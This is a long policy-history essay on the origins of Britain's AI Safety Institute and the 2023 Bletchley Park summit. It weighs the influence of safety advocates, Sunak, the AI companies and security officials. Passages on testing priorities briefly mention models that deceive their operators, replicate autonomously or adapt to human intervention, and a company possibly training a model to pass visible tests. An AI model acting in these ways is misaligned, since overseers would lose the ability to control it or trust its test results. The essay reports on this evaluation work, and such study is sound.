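The first big public warning came in late March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on extreme risks from AI for years, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

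Britain did not impose the moratorium the letter called for. If the letter helped change the taskforce's direction, it did so by making extreme risk a respectable subject, and it had only mixed success at that. Some of the signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited disagreed with it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru's institute dismissed the idea of existentially dangerous AI as hype that companies used to attract money.

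One signatory was Ian Hogarth, a London technology investor. On 13 April the Financial Times published his essay, Hogarth (2023), *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which spread widely. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. For the 2021 edition, he and his co-author counted the people at the leading laboratories who worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They found fewer than 100, including about 2 percent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 percent at OpenAI.

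Hogarth wanted legislators to question the heads of AI companies under oath and governments to control access to the most advanced chips. He also imagined confining the most dangerous research to one secure site, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. He did not propose a government testing institute. The closest he came was complaining that only private companies could examine their models in unrestrained form, with no oversight from governments or academics. He thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up. Two months later he was in charge of the British taskforce, although no such catastrophe had happened.

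Hogarth's essay fits the policy-window account rather well. Hogarth, an investor, dated his alarm to a dinner in February 2023 where the guests discussed ChatGPT and other recent systems, so he was reacting to the same shock as everyone else. But he could draw on data, arguments and a small research field that already existed. His chart of the computing power behind large models came from Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others, and Heim had co-written GovAI's advice to the government in 2022.

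The letter and the essay both came out before 24 April, when ministers still announced an industrial programme, so neither had an immediate effect on the taskforce's purpose. They might have had a delayed effect, since officials settle the contents of a £100 million announcement well in advance, but the dates alone can't show this.

### The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement

In Downing Street on 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration about AI, invited them to a summit in November, and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release.

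The only known document that fits is the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, after the meeting.

The date of the meeting is well established. The UK government published *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) the same day, and TIME also places the meeting in May, about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June. Sunak could not have meant the pause letter either, because few people at the leading laboratories had signed it, as Roose (2023) noted in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. So either Sunak had advance word of the extinction statement or TIME's sources misremembered.

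Roose's account makes the first possible. The Center for AI Safety initially showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then circulated at the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. Someone could have told Downing Street about it. But Sunak also had public reasons to raise the same subject on 24 May. That month Altman had testified to the US Senate about the dangers of AI, and he and two colleagues had just proposed an international agency to oversee it, like the one for nuclear energy. Someone recalling a conversation about these warnings more than a year later could easily have confused them with the more famous statement.

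The second possibility seems somewhat more likely. The government mentioned no declaration, summit invitation or promise of early access in its statement that day, although TIME's sources recalled all three. The sources may have combined several weeks of contacts into one event. But governments leave a lot out of press statements, so TIME's version could still be right.

The extinction statement, at least in its published form, came too late to have started the government's change of direction, because Sunak was already talking about guardrails and existential threats in May. It could still have strengthened that change. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the pioneers of AI were warning about "the most extreme risks of all". Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading companies had by then signed the statement, and their signatures made his claim much easier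 to defend in public.

The statement and the taskforce also had people in common. CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who worked on alignment, had first proposed the statement. By September he was helping the taskforce plan its research, and the Center for AI Safety was one of its partners.

### Hogarth's appointment and the official already in place

The UK government announced Hogarth as unpaid chair on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Sunak had instructed him to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out the right guardrails for the technology (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). So Hogarth received a safety mandate with the job. Ministers had just read, or at least heard of, an essay in which he warned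 of human extinction, so choosing him was part of the change in purpose, not the cause of it.

Credit for details from this period is easy to overstate. In April, ministers promised that the taskforce would report directly to the prime minister. Blair and Hague urged the same arrangement on 13 June in their second report, this one on AI, so its inclusion in the 18 June announcement of the appointment is weak evidence that their report had any influence.

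Nitarshan Rajkumar is a better candidate for influence from inside government. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him as an adviser, and he interrupted his doctorate to join her department in April. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants there. Hogarth wrote in the government's first progress report on the taskforce, in September, that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in AI safety.

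Rajkumar was advising the responsible minister during the weeks in which the taskforce changed, so the timing fits unusually well with his having influenced the change. However, Hogarth was praising a colleague and did not say which decisions Rajkumar had influenced. Hogarth also credited him with three years of work on frontier AI, not specifically on safety. Rajkumar's influence supports the idea that one informed adviser could matter a great deal in Whitehall, but it is less clear how much credit the older safety community can claim for that influence.

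### The promise of early access

In his June speech, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME reported that officials had agreed on those words with the companies but not on what they meant in practice, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to settle their meaning.

The most generous reading was that Britain would receive the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Testers who have the weights can study the inside of a model and alter it, as well as ask it questions. A second reading was that the models would run on secure government computers, where testers could safely ask about nuclear secrets or weapons. The least generous reading was that Britain would get a link to a model on the company's own machines, which would let the company watch the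 tests.

The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Relations became strained. Officials then realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

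The remaining problem was that a company that could see the tests might train its model to behave well on them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models and use harmless substitutes. For example, a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus can probably do so for a dangerous one.

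The agreement had a limitation. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could identify dangers but not rule them out, and that some necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies. The agreement also took much longer to arrange than the speeches implied. Two months after Sunak's announcement, in an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Hogarth would not say what access the government had, if any. On 26 October, Sunak nevertheless boasted of "privileged access" in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). A week later, ministers were still saying they would seek to extend the companies' pledge from the taskforce to the new institute. By May 2024, the institute had tested a frontier model before its release.

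Safety organisations had made the request for access less strange. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to see whether the models could copy themselves and survive without human help. So those companies had some experience of giving outsiders access, and officials could point to a working example. Even so, Sunak was able to bring three chief executives to the Cabinet table, which a nonprofit could not have done.

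### Who built it

The department had one AI researcher in June 2023. After 11 weeks Hogarth told the Lords committee that the taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise and about 50 years of experience between them. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, he put the technical team at more than 30.

The table below lists the main people and the first partner organisations. Hogarth announced most of them in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report.

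| Name | Earlier connection to AI safety | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Counted alignment researchers for the State of AI report; invested in Anthropic | Chair from June 2023 |
| Matt Clifford | Mainly commercial: two of DeepMind's founders invested in his company | Vice-chair of the advisory board; joint lead on the summit |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher in frontier AI | Adviser to the technology secretary from April 2023 |
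| Jade Leung | Worked at GovAI, then on governance at OpenAI | Joined in October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director in 2024, later chief scientist |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford professor of machine learning | First research director |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research at OpenAI; co-founded ARC, the parent of ARC Evals | Advisory board |
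| ARC Evals and Redwood Research | Nonprofits working on catastrophic risk from AI | Partners on risks just beyond the current frontier |
| Center for AI Safety | Published the extinction statement | Partner for contact with other scientists |
| RAND | Policy research institute with a long record in national security | Partner on the same work as ARC Evals |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity firm | Partner on AI and cyber risk |
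| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit working on public input into technology | Partner on tests of social effects |

Hogarth and Clifford, the two most prominent outsiders, came from technology investment. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, and he chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. The campaign group The Citizens pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind had invested in his company. That is a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but not evidence that he had worked on AI safety.

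People from the community mostly worked one level down, designing and running the tests. In the September report, Hogarth listed five places where his researchers had worked. Three were safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley. The other two were DeepMind and Microsoft. Irving and Christiano had written a well-known 2018 paper with Amodei on using debate between AI systems to keep them honest.

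Hiring such people was difficult. Hogarth told the Lords that candidates could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. But he told TIME that pay had not been a barrier, because a "community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. Hogarth was promoting his own recruitment effort, but the hiring figures support his claim. Within 11 weeks, a government department had found ten specialists in a field where, two years earlier, the leading companies together had employed fewer than 100.

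Many of the others had no such background. Gal and Chris Summerfield, both research directors, were mainstream academics. Bengio, who joined the advisory board, had been a leading AI researcher for decades but became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only around the time of the 2023 letters. Under the definition used here, his involvement owes more to alarm at the new AI systems than to the older safety community.

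### Rival explanations

Sunak's personal interest is the most obvious alternative explanation. A former government adviser told the Telegraph that the prime minister had "zeroed in on it as his legacy moment" (Titcomb, 2023, *'This is his climate change'*). Sunak remained interested in AI after leaving office. In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), he described building his own AI tools and argued that a prime minister can drive only a handful of personal priorities through the system. By then he was also advising Anthropic and Microsoft.

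This explains the speed and the access to power, but it explains the focus on danger much less well. Sunak had been just as interested in AI in March and April, when his government chose to wait on regulation and fund adoption. In the 2026 interview he talked mostly about jobs and about using AI more widely. If he wanted to be remembered for AI, he could have put AI tutors in every school, so something or someone must have persuaded him that danger was the better theme.

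One possible answer is national advantage. Shabbir Merali, who had worked on AI strategy at the Foreign Office, told Titcomb that this was something Britain "can actually lead on". Safety research also suited the budget. Hogarth noted that companies were spending $100 million on training a single model, about what the taskforce had in total, whereas safety research was much cheaper. Britain could not buy a sovereign rival to GPT-4 for £100 million, and officials would have discovered this with or without safety advocates. However, they could still have spent the money on AI for hospitals and tax offices, as the April plan envisaged, so the cost of competing explains why they gave up on a sovereign model better than it explains why they chose safety.

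The Vaccine Taskforce gave officials a precedent for an outside chair with authority to decide quickly, which probably saved months. But ministers chose that model in April, when the programme was about capability, so it has little to do with the later shift to safety.

The AI companies had their own reasons to want a testing body, since a voluntary institute could reassure the public but could not block a product. On launch day, executives from seven companies endorsed it, including Meta and Amazon, which had no particular ties to the safety community. One lobbyist complained to Titcomb of "regulatory capture happening in real time", arguing that an obsession with extreme risk would lead to licences that only large companies could afford. The government did not introduce licences, and it asked for model weights that the companies badly wanted to keep to themselves, so capture is too strong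 a word. But the institute did need the companies' consent, because without their models it would have had nothing to test before release. The companies might have accepted almost any friendly tester.

Of the other groups that might deserve credit, national security officials are the hardest to assess because they leave the fewest public records. They held three of the seven seats on the first advisory board, including one for the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute's early work on cyberattacks and biological weapons also clearly fell within their responsibilities. They might well have started testing models even if safety advocates had not pushed for it.

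Some testimony from the Lords hearing suggests that the push came from elsewhere. Hogarth said the taskforce had put security first because people in the frontier AI field had started to point to cyber and biological risks. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member of the AI Council, said he had chaired a group to gather ideas for the taskforce on the department's behalf. The group had no defence ideas, and one example of its work involved the call centres people use to deal with government.

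Lawrence's group is about the closest example on record of a taskforce without the safety community. Its members were capable, had the department's support and knew about ChatGPT, and they thought about public services. Lawrence added that defence is a closed world whose ideas are hard for outsiders to get, so his group's silence doesn't prove that security officials had none. He also wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Without the safety community, Britain might have had a taskforce for call centres and a separate, secret unit for cyber risks.

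### Politico and the charge of effective altruist influence

In September 2023 a Politico investigation into effective altruist influence on Sunak's new approach to AI described the taskforce's strong ties to the movement. The association was awkward at the time because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, was awaiting trial for fraud after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

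Titcomb reported that people close to the taskforce dismissed the article, and one source said the inside joke was that "they're not effective or altruists". An AI researcher defended the ties on the grounds that, until that year, effective altruists had been the only people thinking about the subject. The joke does not address the ties, and the researcher acknowledged them, arguing in effect that a government in a hurry had few other people to turn to.

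That reason is a little overstated, since Trail of Bits and RAND were also available, but it points to a weakness in arguing from ties alone. If effective altruists made up much of the field, any government that hired experts in catastrophic AI risk would have acquired ties to them, whether or not they had lobbied for the taskforce. The ties are good evidence about staffing but much weaker evidence about who persuaded Sunak.

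Some of the ties were also less informative than they looked. Titcomb reported that FTX had awarded grants to three of the six partner organisations. The Alignment Research Center had returned the money, Redwood Research had never received it, and the Collective Intelligence Project was unsure whether it could spend it. The Collective Intelligence Project's role was to study social effects, whereas critics had complained about an obsession with the apocalypse.

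At the end of October, Byline Times (2023) published a separate investigation by The Citizens, which argued that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce and that it included adherents of effective altruism. The two complaints imply different causes. One would expect private interests to create an institute that was useful to AI companies and their investors, and a movement worried about extinction to create one that annoyed them. Hogarth is hard to place in either group, since he had shares in Anthropic and had publicly called for turning companies like it into something resembling CERN. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them, and Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, pressed the government to publish the details.

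Baroness Harding observed that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hogarth replied that urgent security risks came first and other work would follow. Whether or not that order was right, a board with different members would probably have chosen a different one.

### What advocates can claim in Britain

Safety advocates have their strongest claim to credit for the content of the institute's work. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) set out four areas for early testing: misuse by criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The last covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, to "autonomously replicate", and to adapt to human attempts to intervene. ARC Evals had been testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation"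 before the taskforce existed, and the taskforce had named it as a partner two months before the paper came out. This shared vocabulary is close to what process tracing calls a smoking gun, and no rival explanation accounts for it. The AI Council's list of harms did not include loss of control, and neither intelligence agencies nor companies had an obvious reason to press for it.

The claim is weaker for the other three areas. Tests for bias, misinformation and effects on democracy would have been central to any institute that grew out of the AI Council's briefing. Security agencies would probably have started work on the threat of cyberattacks before long. Biological weapons fall in between, because the government had its own experts on these weapons but had not connected them with people who understood AI models.

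The £100 million taskforce already existed, so the question is whether it would have become a separate safety institute without the safety community. In November the government separated the safety team from the work on capability and public services, made it permanent, and promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, provided the need remained. Donelan introduced the plan by calling ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment". That supports the view that the shock of ChatGPT was enough on its own, as does the AI Council's early proposal for testing. But the only plans known to have come from outside the safety community made testing part of a wider programme for AI adoption. As a rough guess, without the community, the chance of a separate British institute for testing frontier models would have been about one in four by the end of 2023 and perhaps two in three by the end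 of 2025.

If those guesses are about right, much of the credit advocates deserve for the institute's existence is for bringing it forward by a year or two, since it was likely to be created anyway. They share that credit with Sunak, whose November summit set a deadline, and with the officials who had learned from buying vaccines how to set up a team in weeks. The public campaign seems to have mattered less than the preparatory work behind it. The government ignored the pause letter's main demand, and the extinction statement appeared after ministers had begun to act, whereas ARC's tests and the researchers from Redwood and elsewhere were available that summer.

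The case for crediting safety advocates is nearly as strong on staffing as on content. Even if there had been no safety community, the taskforce could have used its budget and the prime minister's backing to hire machine-learning researchers from universities, and it did hire some. But it would have struggled to find people who had already spent years on dangerous capabilities and would take a large pay cut to test for them. Without them, an institute with the same money would probably have spent its first year learning what to test.

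## The Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted 28 governments, the leading AI companies and a small group of researchers and campaigners at Bletchley Park. Opinio Juris describes the summit as the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI models and their safety. Safety advocates did a good deal to shape its subject, though they probably had little influence on the decision to hold it.

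### The Lords' proposal of 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had called for a global AI summit more than five years earlier, in *AI in the UK* (2018). It wanted the government to convene the summit by the end of 2019, and the Law Gazette reported that the purpose was a common framework for developing and deploying AI ethically. *The Lords AI Committee Report* (Baindur 2018), a blogger's running commentary, gives London as the venue and adds that 11 of the 13 committee members had declared interests in organisations working on AI.

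This committee took evidence from Bostrom and the Cambridge centre, mostly set aside the safety community's case, and judged the real risks of AI to be mundane. It still wanted a summit, so support for a British AI summit did not depend on worry about superintelligence. But the government didn't hold one. In 2018 no shock had made AI urgent, and no prime minister had taken up the idea.

### How Sunak came to propose a summit

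Sunak gave his own account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft's podcast Tools and Weapons. He said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to Downing Street in May 2023 and told him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and would bring new risks that political leaders needed to prepare for. After thinking about this overnight, he told his team that world leaders needed a dedicated forum on AI and that the companies had to take part, because they, not governments, were building the technology. Some officials were nervous about organising a summit on a new subject in about six months.

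In TIME's account, by contrast, Sunak raises the risks himself and invites his visitors to a summit that Britain is already planning. If he had the idea only the day after the meeting, he can't have issued invitations during it. The joint statement from the day of the meeting fits his version better. According to the Reuters report that the Inquirer ran as *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, the participants discussed only "possible avenues for international collaboration". This is another reason to think TIME's sources merged several weeks of contacts into one meeting. But Sunak was recalling the events three years later, when he was advising Anthropic, so he had some reason to remember its chief executive as a responsible man who had warned him.

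In neither version do the chief executives ask for a summit. If Sunak is right, they supplied the alarm and he supplied the idea.

ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recounts that he announced the summit in June on a visit to the White House, days after the extinction statement came out. The statement therefore came too late to give him the idea, though it was in time to help him win support for it. President Biden backed Britain as host and agreed to send his vice president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was also supportive.

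How much credit the safety community deserves for this depends mainly on how much it influenced the three executives. Without the advocates, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would still have been surprised by their own progress in early 2023, and their leaders would still have had reasons to meet the prime minister. They might have talked less about extinction and more about disinformation and cyberattacks. Sunak could easily still have held a summit in response, though probably a broader one.

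### The choice of frontier AI

Sunak appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives to prepare the summit. Clifford was a technology investor and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who, according to Edgar, had also been Britain's negotiator for the G7 and G20. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, was senior to both. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to the summit. None of the three had made his career in a safety organisation.

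Safety organisations did have access to the people around them. That summer CLTR briefed Downing Street advisers on a paper about regulating frontier models, which it had written with GovAI and people from the AI companies. It was also arranging for Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, to spend a day a week in the department before the summit. Clifford had spoken at an effective altruism conference in London in June, where he urged the audience to consider working in government and warned that hyping the apocalypse was not a good way to persuade policymakers.

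*On the UK Summit* (Mowshowitz, 2023) lists the summit's five objectives, which Clifford shared in September. Four were about risk: a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, and areas for joint safety work. The fifth was to demonstrate the good that safe AI could do.

British officials explained the narrow focus on diplomatic grounds. Joe White, the technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating other forums' work, such as the G7's. The G7 was writing a code of conduct for AI companies, and the OECD already had general principles for AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains that the existing forums either concentrated on other questions or consisted mainly of rich countries. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including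 China, Nigeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, belonged to none of the main forums.

Britain's need for a distinctive summit subject is a serious rival to the view that advocates set the agenda, since most of the familiar subjects were taken by mid-2023. But that need doesn't explain why Britain chose frontier risk over military AI, AI in poor countries or AI's effects on jobs, which also lacked a dedicated summit of world leaders. Frontier risk was easier to choose because the safety community had already defined it, written papers on it and trained people who could explain it to ministers.

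The taskforce's researchers, many of whom had come from that community, also supplied much of the material. On the first day they opened the roundtables with ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. An ordinary diplomatic team would have brought slides about principles and probably no demonstrations. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that the taskforce's early work had "animated" the discussions, although much of it had not been peer reviewed.

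### The invitation to China

Sunak told the podcast that leaving China out would have been easier. He consulted Biden, the secretary of state and the national security adviser before deciding that any lasting agreement would need China, the other country building advanced AI. The organisers then split the summit so that China joined the broad discussions on the first day and a ministerial meeting on the second, while Sunak chaired a separate session on testing for a smaller group of friendly governments and companies. Clifford told MPs that this was the plan from early on and did not reflect a quarrel. Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and Britain would not discuss intrusive security tests with China.

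In an interview with ChinaTalk, Clifford called the global part of the summit "thin" and the Western part "thick", but he found the Chinese easier to persuade than he had expected. When he visited the Beijing Academy of AI, its researchers presented a list of risks much like one he might have read on an effective altruism forum, including autonomous replication and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He didn't know whether they had taken the categories from Western writers. If they had, the safety community had made the negotiations easier by publishing for years in a field with few other authors, without lobbying anyone.

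Clifford gave some of the credit to timing. In late 2023, American export controls on chips seemed to be working and China felt behind. He suspected that by the following May, as Chinese confidence recovered, even the thin agreement might have been impossible.

### What the participants agreed

All 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or through problems controlling systems whose goals differ from human intentions. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries, and also affirmed the importance of fairness, privacy, human rights and reducing bias. The declaration imposed no obligations, and Clifford described it to MPs as a public statement of "the sense of the countries".

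They also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio would chair a panel of experts nominated by the governments, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small British secretariat would do the drafting. The panel was to summarise existing research in time for the next summit, without making recommendations. Sunak compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

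Britain had been proposing an expert panel and meetings every six months since at least mid-October, when Fortune (2023) described a draft of the communiqué. Von der Leyen had also called for something similar to the IPCC, so that model did not come from the safety community alone. The community contributed more indirectly. Mian told MPs that the government had got to know Bengio through the taskforce's advisory board. It wanted him partly because he would commit to finishing in six months, whereas Clifford feared that a new United Nations body on AI would take much longer.

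Fewer parties joined the agreement on testing, under which nine companies would work with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added Mistral, a French company that favoured open models, and Elon Musk's X. Clifford said governments should test a model in the form the public would receive. A chat interface was enough for testing a chatbot, but testers needed the full model if the company planned to publish it.

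He also admitted that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". TIME called the deal light on details and pointed out that three of the companies had already promised Britain early access in June. The deal added the other six companies and the other governments.

South Korea agreed to host a second summit within about six months, and France agreed to host a third. Before the meeting, Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and all the biggest ones did, including Meta. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator who takes extinction risk seriously, counted the publication of these policies among the most substantial results.

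### The summit against the advocates' aims

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI and the safety company Conjecture published a scale in *Taking control* for judging the summit's outcome as insufficient, adequate or excellent. The table below compares his main conditions with the results.

| Condition | Level on Miotti's scale | Result at Bletchley |
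|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on common principles | Failure would be insufficient | Met in general terms |
| All attendees acknowledge extinction risk | Adequate | They acknowledged "catastrophic" harm |
| Agreement in principle to limit the scaling-up of models | Adequate | None |
| Companies must prove that very advanced systems are safe | Adequate | Voluntary testing by governments |
| An international regime for frontier AI becomes a priority | Adequate | Two more summits and a scientific report |
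| Concrete limits and an end to the race to build general AI | Excellent | None |

By this measure the summit was insufficient, though at the upper end of that category. Even its acknowledgement of danger was limited. According to the official summary quoted by CSIS, delegates in the session on loss of control judged current systems "relatively easily controlled".

Miotti's proposals went much further than anything governments were considering. He wanted them to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT, except inside a single international laboratory. Clifford expected companies to spend between 10 and 100 times as much on their 2024 models as OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4, so a ban at that level would have stopped the next generation. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, also asked for more than they got. In a joint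 statement, they called for mandatory registration of powerful models and for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Other advocates were happier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience saw "real, if high-level, progress". Mowshowitz regretted that the declaration left out existential risk, but wrote that such an agreement would have thrilled him six months earlier. Outside the community, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, that the results were at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks before.

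These verdicts differ partly because the advocates wanted different things. ARC Evals and Anthropic had promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to tie its safeguards to what tests show its models can do. The organisers put a version of this on the agenda. Miotti considered such policies a failure in themselves, because companies would set their own limits and outsiders would have to prove danger. Advocates who worked with governments and companies therefore got much of what they asked for, while those who wanted to stop the race got almost nothing. But the first group may have had less influence than this suggests, because people who ask only for what a government is likely to grant will usually appear influential.

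### A prime minister in search of a legacy

Many observers at the time explained the summit more simply, as an effort to raise Sunak's standing and Britain's. *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* (O'Malley, 2023) calls it Sunak's "brainchild" and an attempt both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure his political legacy. ITPro Today described Sunak as the deeply unpopular leader of a country struggling for relevance after Brexit. Gill suspected that he was thinking about his legacy and perhaps about a future job in Silicon Valley.

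All of this is plausible, and it largely explains why there was a summit and why it had to happen quickly. An election was due by January 2025, and a prime minister who expected to lose it could not wait for the United Nations to act.

But if the desire for a legacy and a world role had been the only motive, the most natural result would have been a summit on opportunity, with investment announcements and a photograph with the chief executives. A summit on ethical principles, as the Lords had wanted, would have served nearly as well. *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, which Marsh wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, suggests that Britain could instead have used its reputation for flexible government to find ways of giving citizens a say in how companies develop AI. Any of these would have put Sunak at the centre of attention without making him talk about human extinction.

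A better version of the legacy explanation is that danger made AI a matter for heads of government instead of trade ministers, and so offered Sunak a larger place in history than a technology fair would. Focusing on uncertain future risks also suited a government that had decided not to legislate, because it could respond with research and testing, whereas dealing with biased welfare algorithms might have required new laws. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that ministers planned no AI bill for the coming session, and that Sunak defended this by arguing that governments first had to understand what the models could do. Ambition may therefore have drawn Sunak toward extreme risk once somebody had made the subject respectable, but it doesn't explain how that happened.

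Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the open letter of March 2023, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache disliked the British approach and had no reason to flatter safety campaigners, but he did have a reason to make Britain look late. ChatGPT and the May meeting would also explain the timing he described about as well as the letter does.

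### The critics and the organisers' reply

The main criticism was that the agenda served large companies and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy, suggested that losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was existential for the patient. Her office had also helped get some civil society leaders invited. Marsh argued that frontier risk already had rich and well-connected supporters. Technology companies had spent €113 million lobbying the EU in a year, while one of the main funds for European campaigners on AI had about €2 million.

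Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, drew a warning from history in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalls that governments once worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". This took effort away from dealing with the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies were exploiting every day. Martin still defended the summit, arguing that the alternative was no summit.

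Clifford and Mian answered the critics before MPs a week after the summit (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, saying that much more powerful models were due within a year. He also denied that the organisers had excluded present harms, citing a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. On regulatory capture, he argued that the summit put the burden on a few very large companies and left small firms alone. Mian added that an institute would stop companies "marking their own homework".

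The reply on capture is fairly persuasive, because a company that wanted to use safety rules against its rivals would gain little from a promise that bound only itself and its largest competitors. The reply on present harms is weaker. Clifford conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and the committee showed how little was being done about other risks. Britain's standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use was voluntary and had produced six reports. Mian could not tell the chair whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes.

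The summit could have crowded out action on such problems, though, only if the government was otherwise likely to act on them. In March, before Sunak proposed the summit, the government had decided to leave them to existing regulators. The summit took up ministers' time and may have given them an excuse not to act, but there is little sign that it replaced any planned action.

### Existence, timing and content

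Advocates deserve least credit for the summit's existence. The Lords had proposed one independently of them, ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and Sunak wanted a high-profile event to host. As a rough guess, Britain would have had about a 60 percent chance of hosting some international AI summit by the end of 2024 without the safety community.

The summit's timing mattered more than usual. By Clifford's account, China might not have taken part if the summit had been held six months later, and a year later Sunak was out of office. But the speed came mostly from Sunak and the three executives who alarmed him. Campaigners can claim credit for little more than the extinction statement, which gave Sunak a good week to announce the plan.

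Without the AI safety community, a British summit would have had perhaps a one in five chance of focusing mainly on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Companies and security officials could have raised cyberattacks and biological weapons, but few people outside the community were pressing the issue of loss of control. On the second day, Sunak told reporters that AI might pose risks "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", the same comparison the Center for AI Safety had published five months earlier.

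## The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the United States would also set up an AI safety institute. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as supporting the department's duties under that order.

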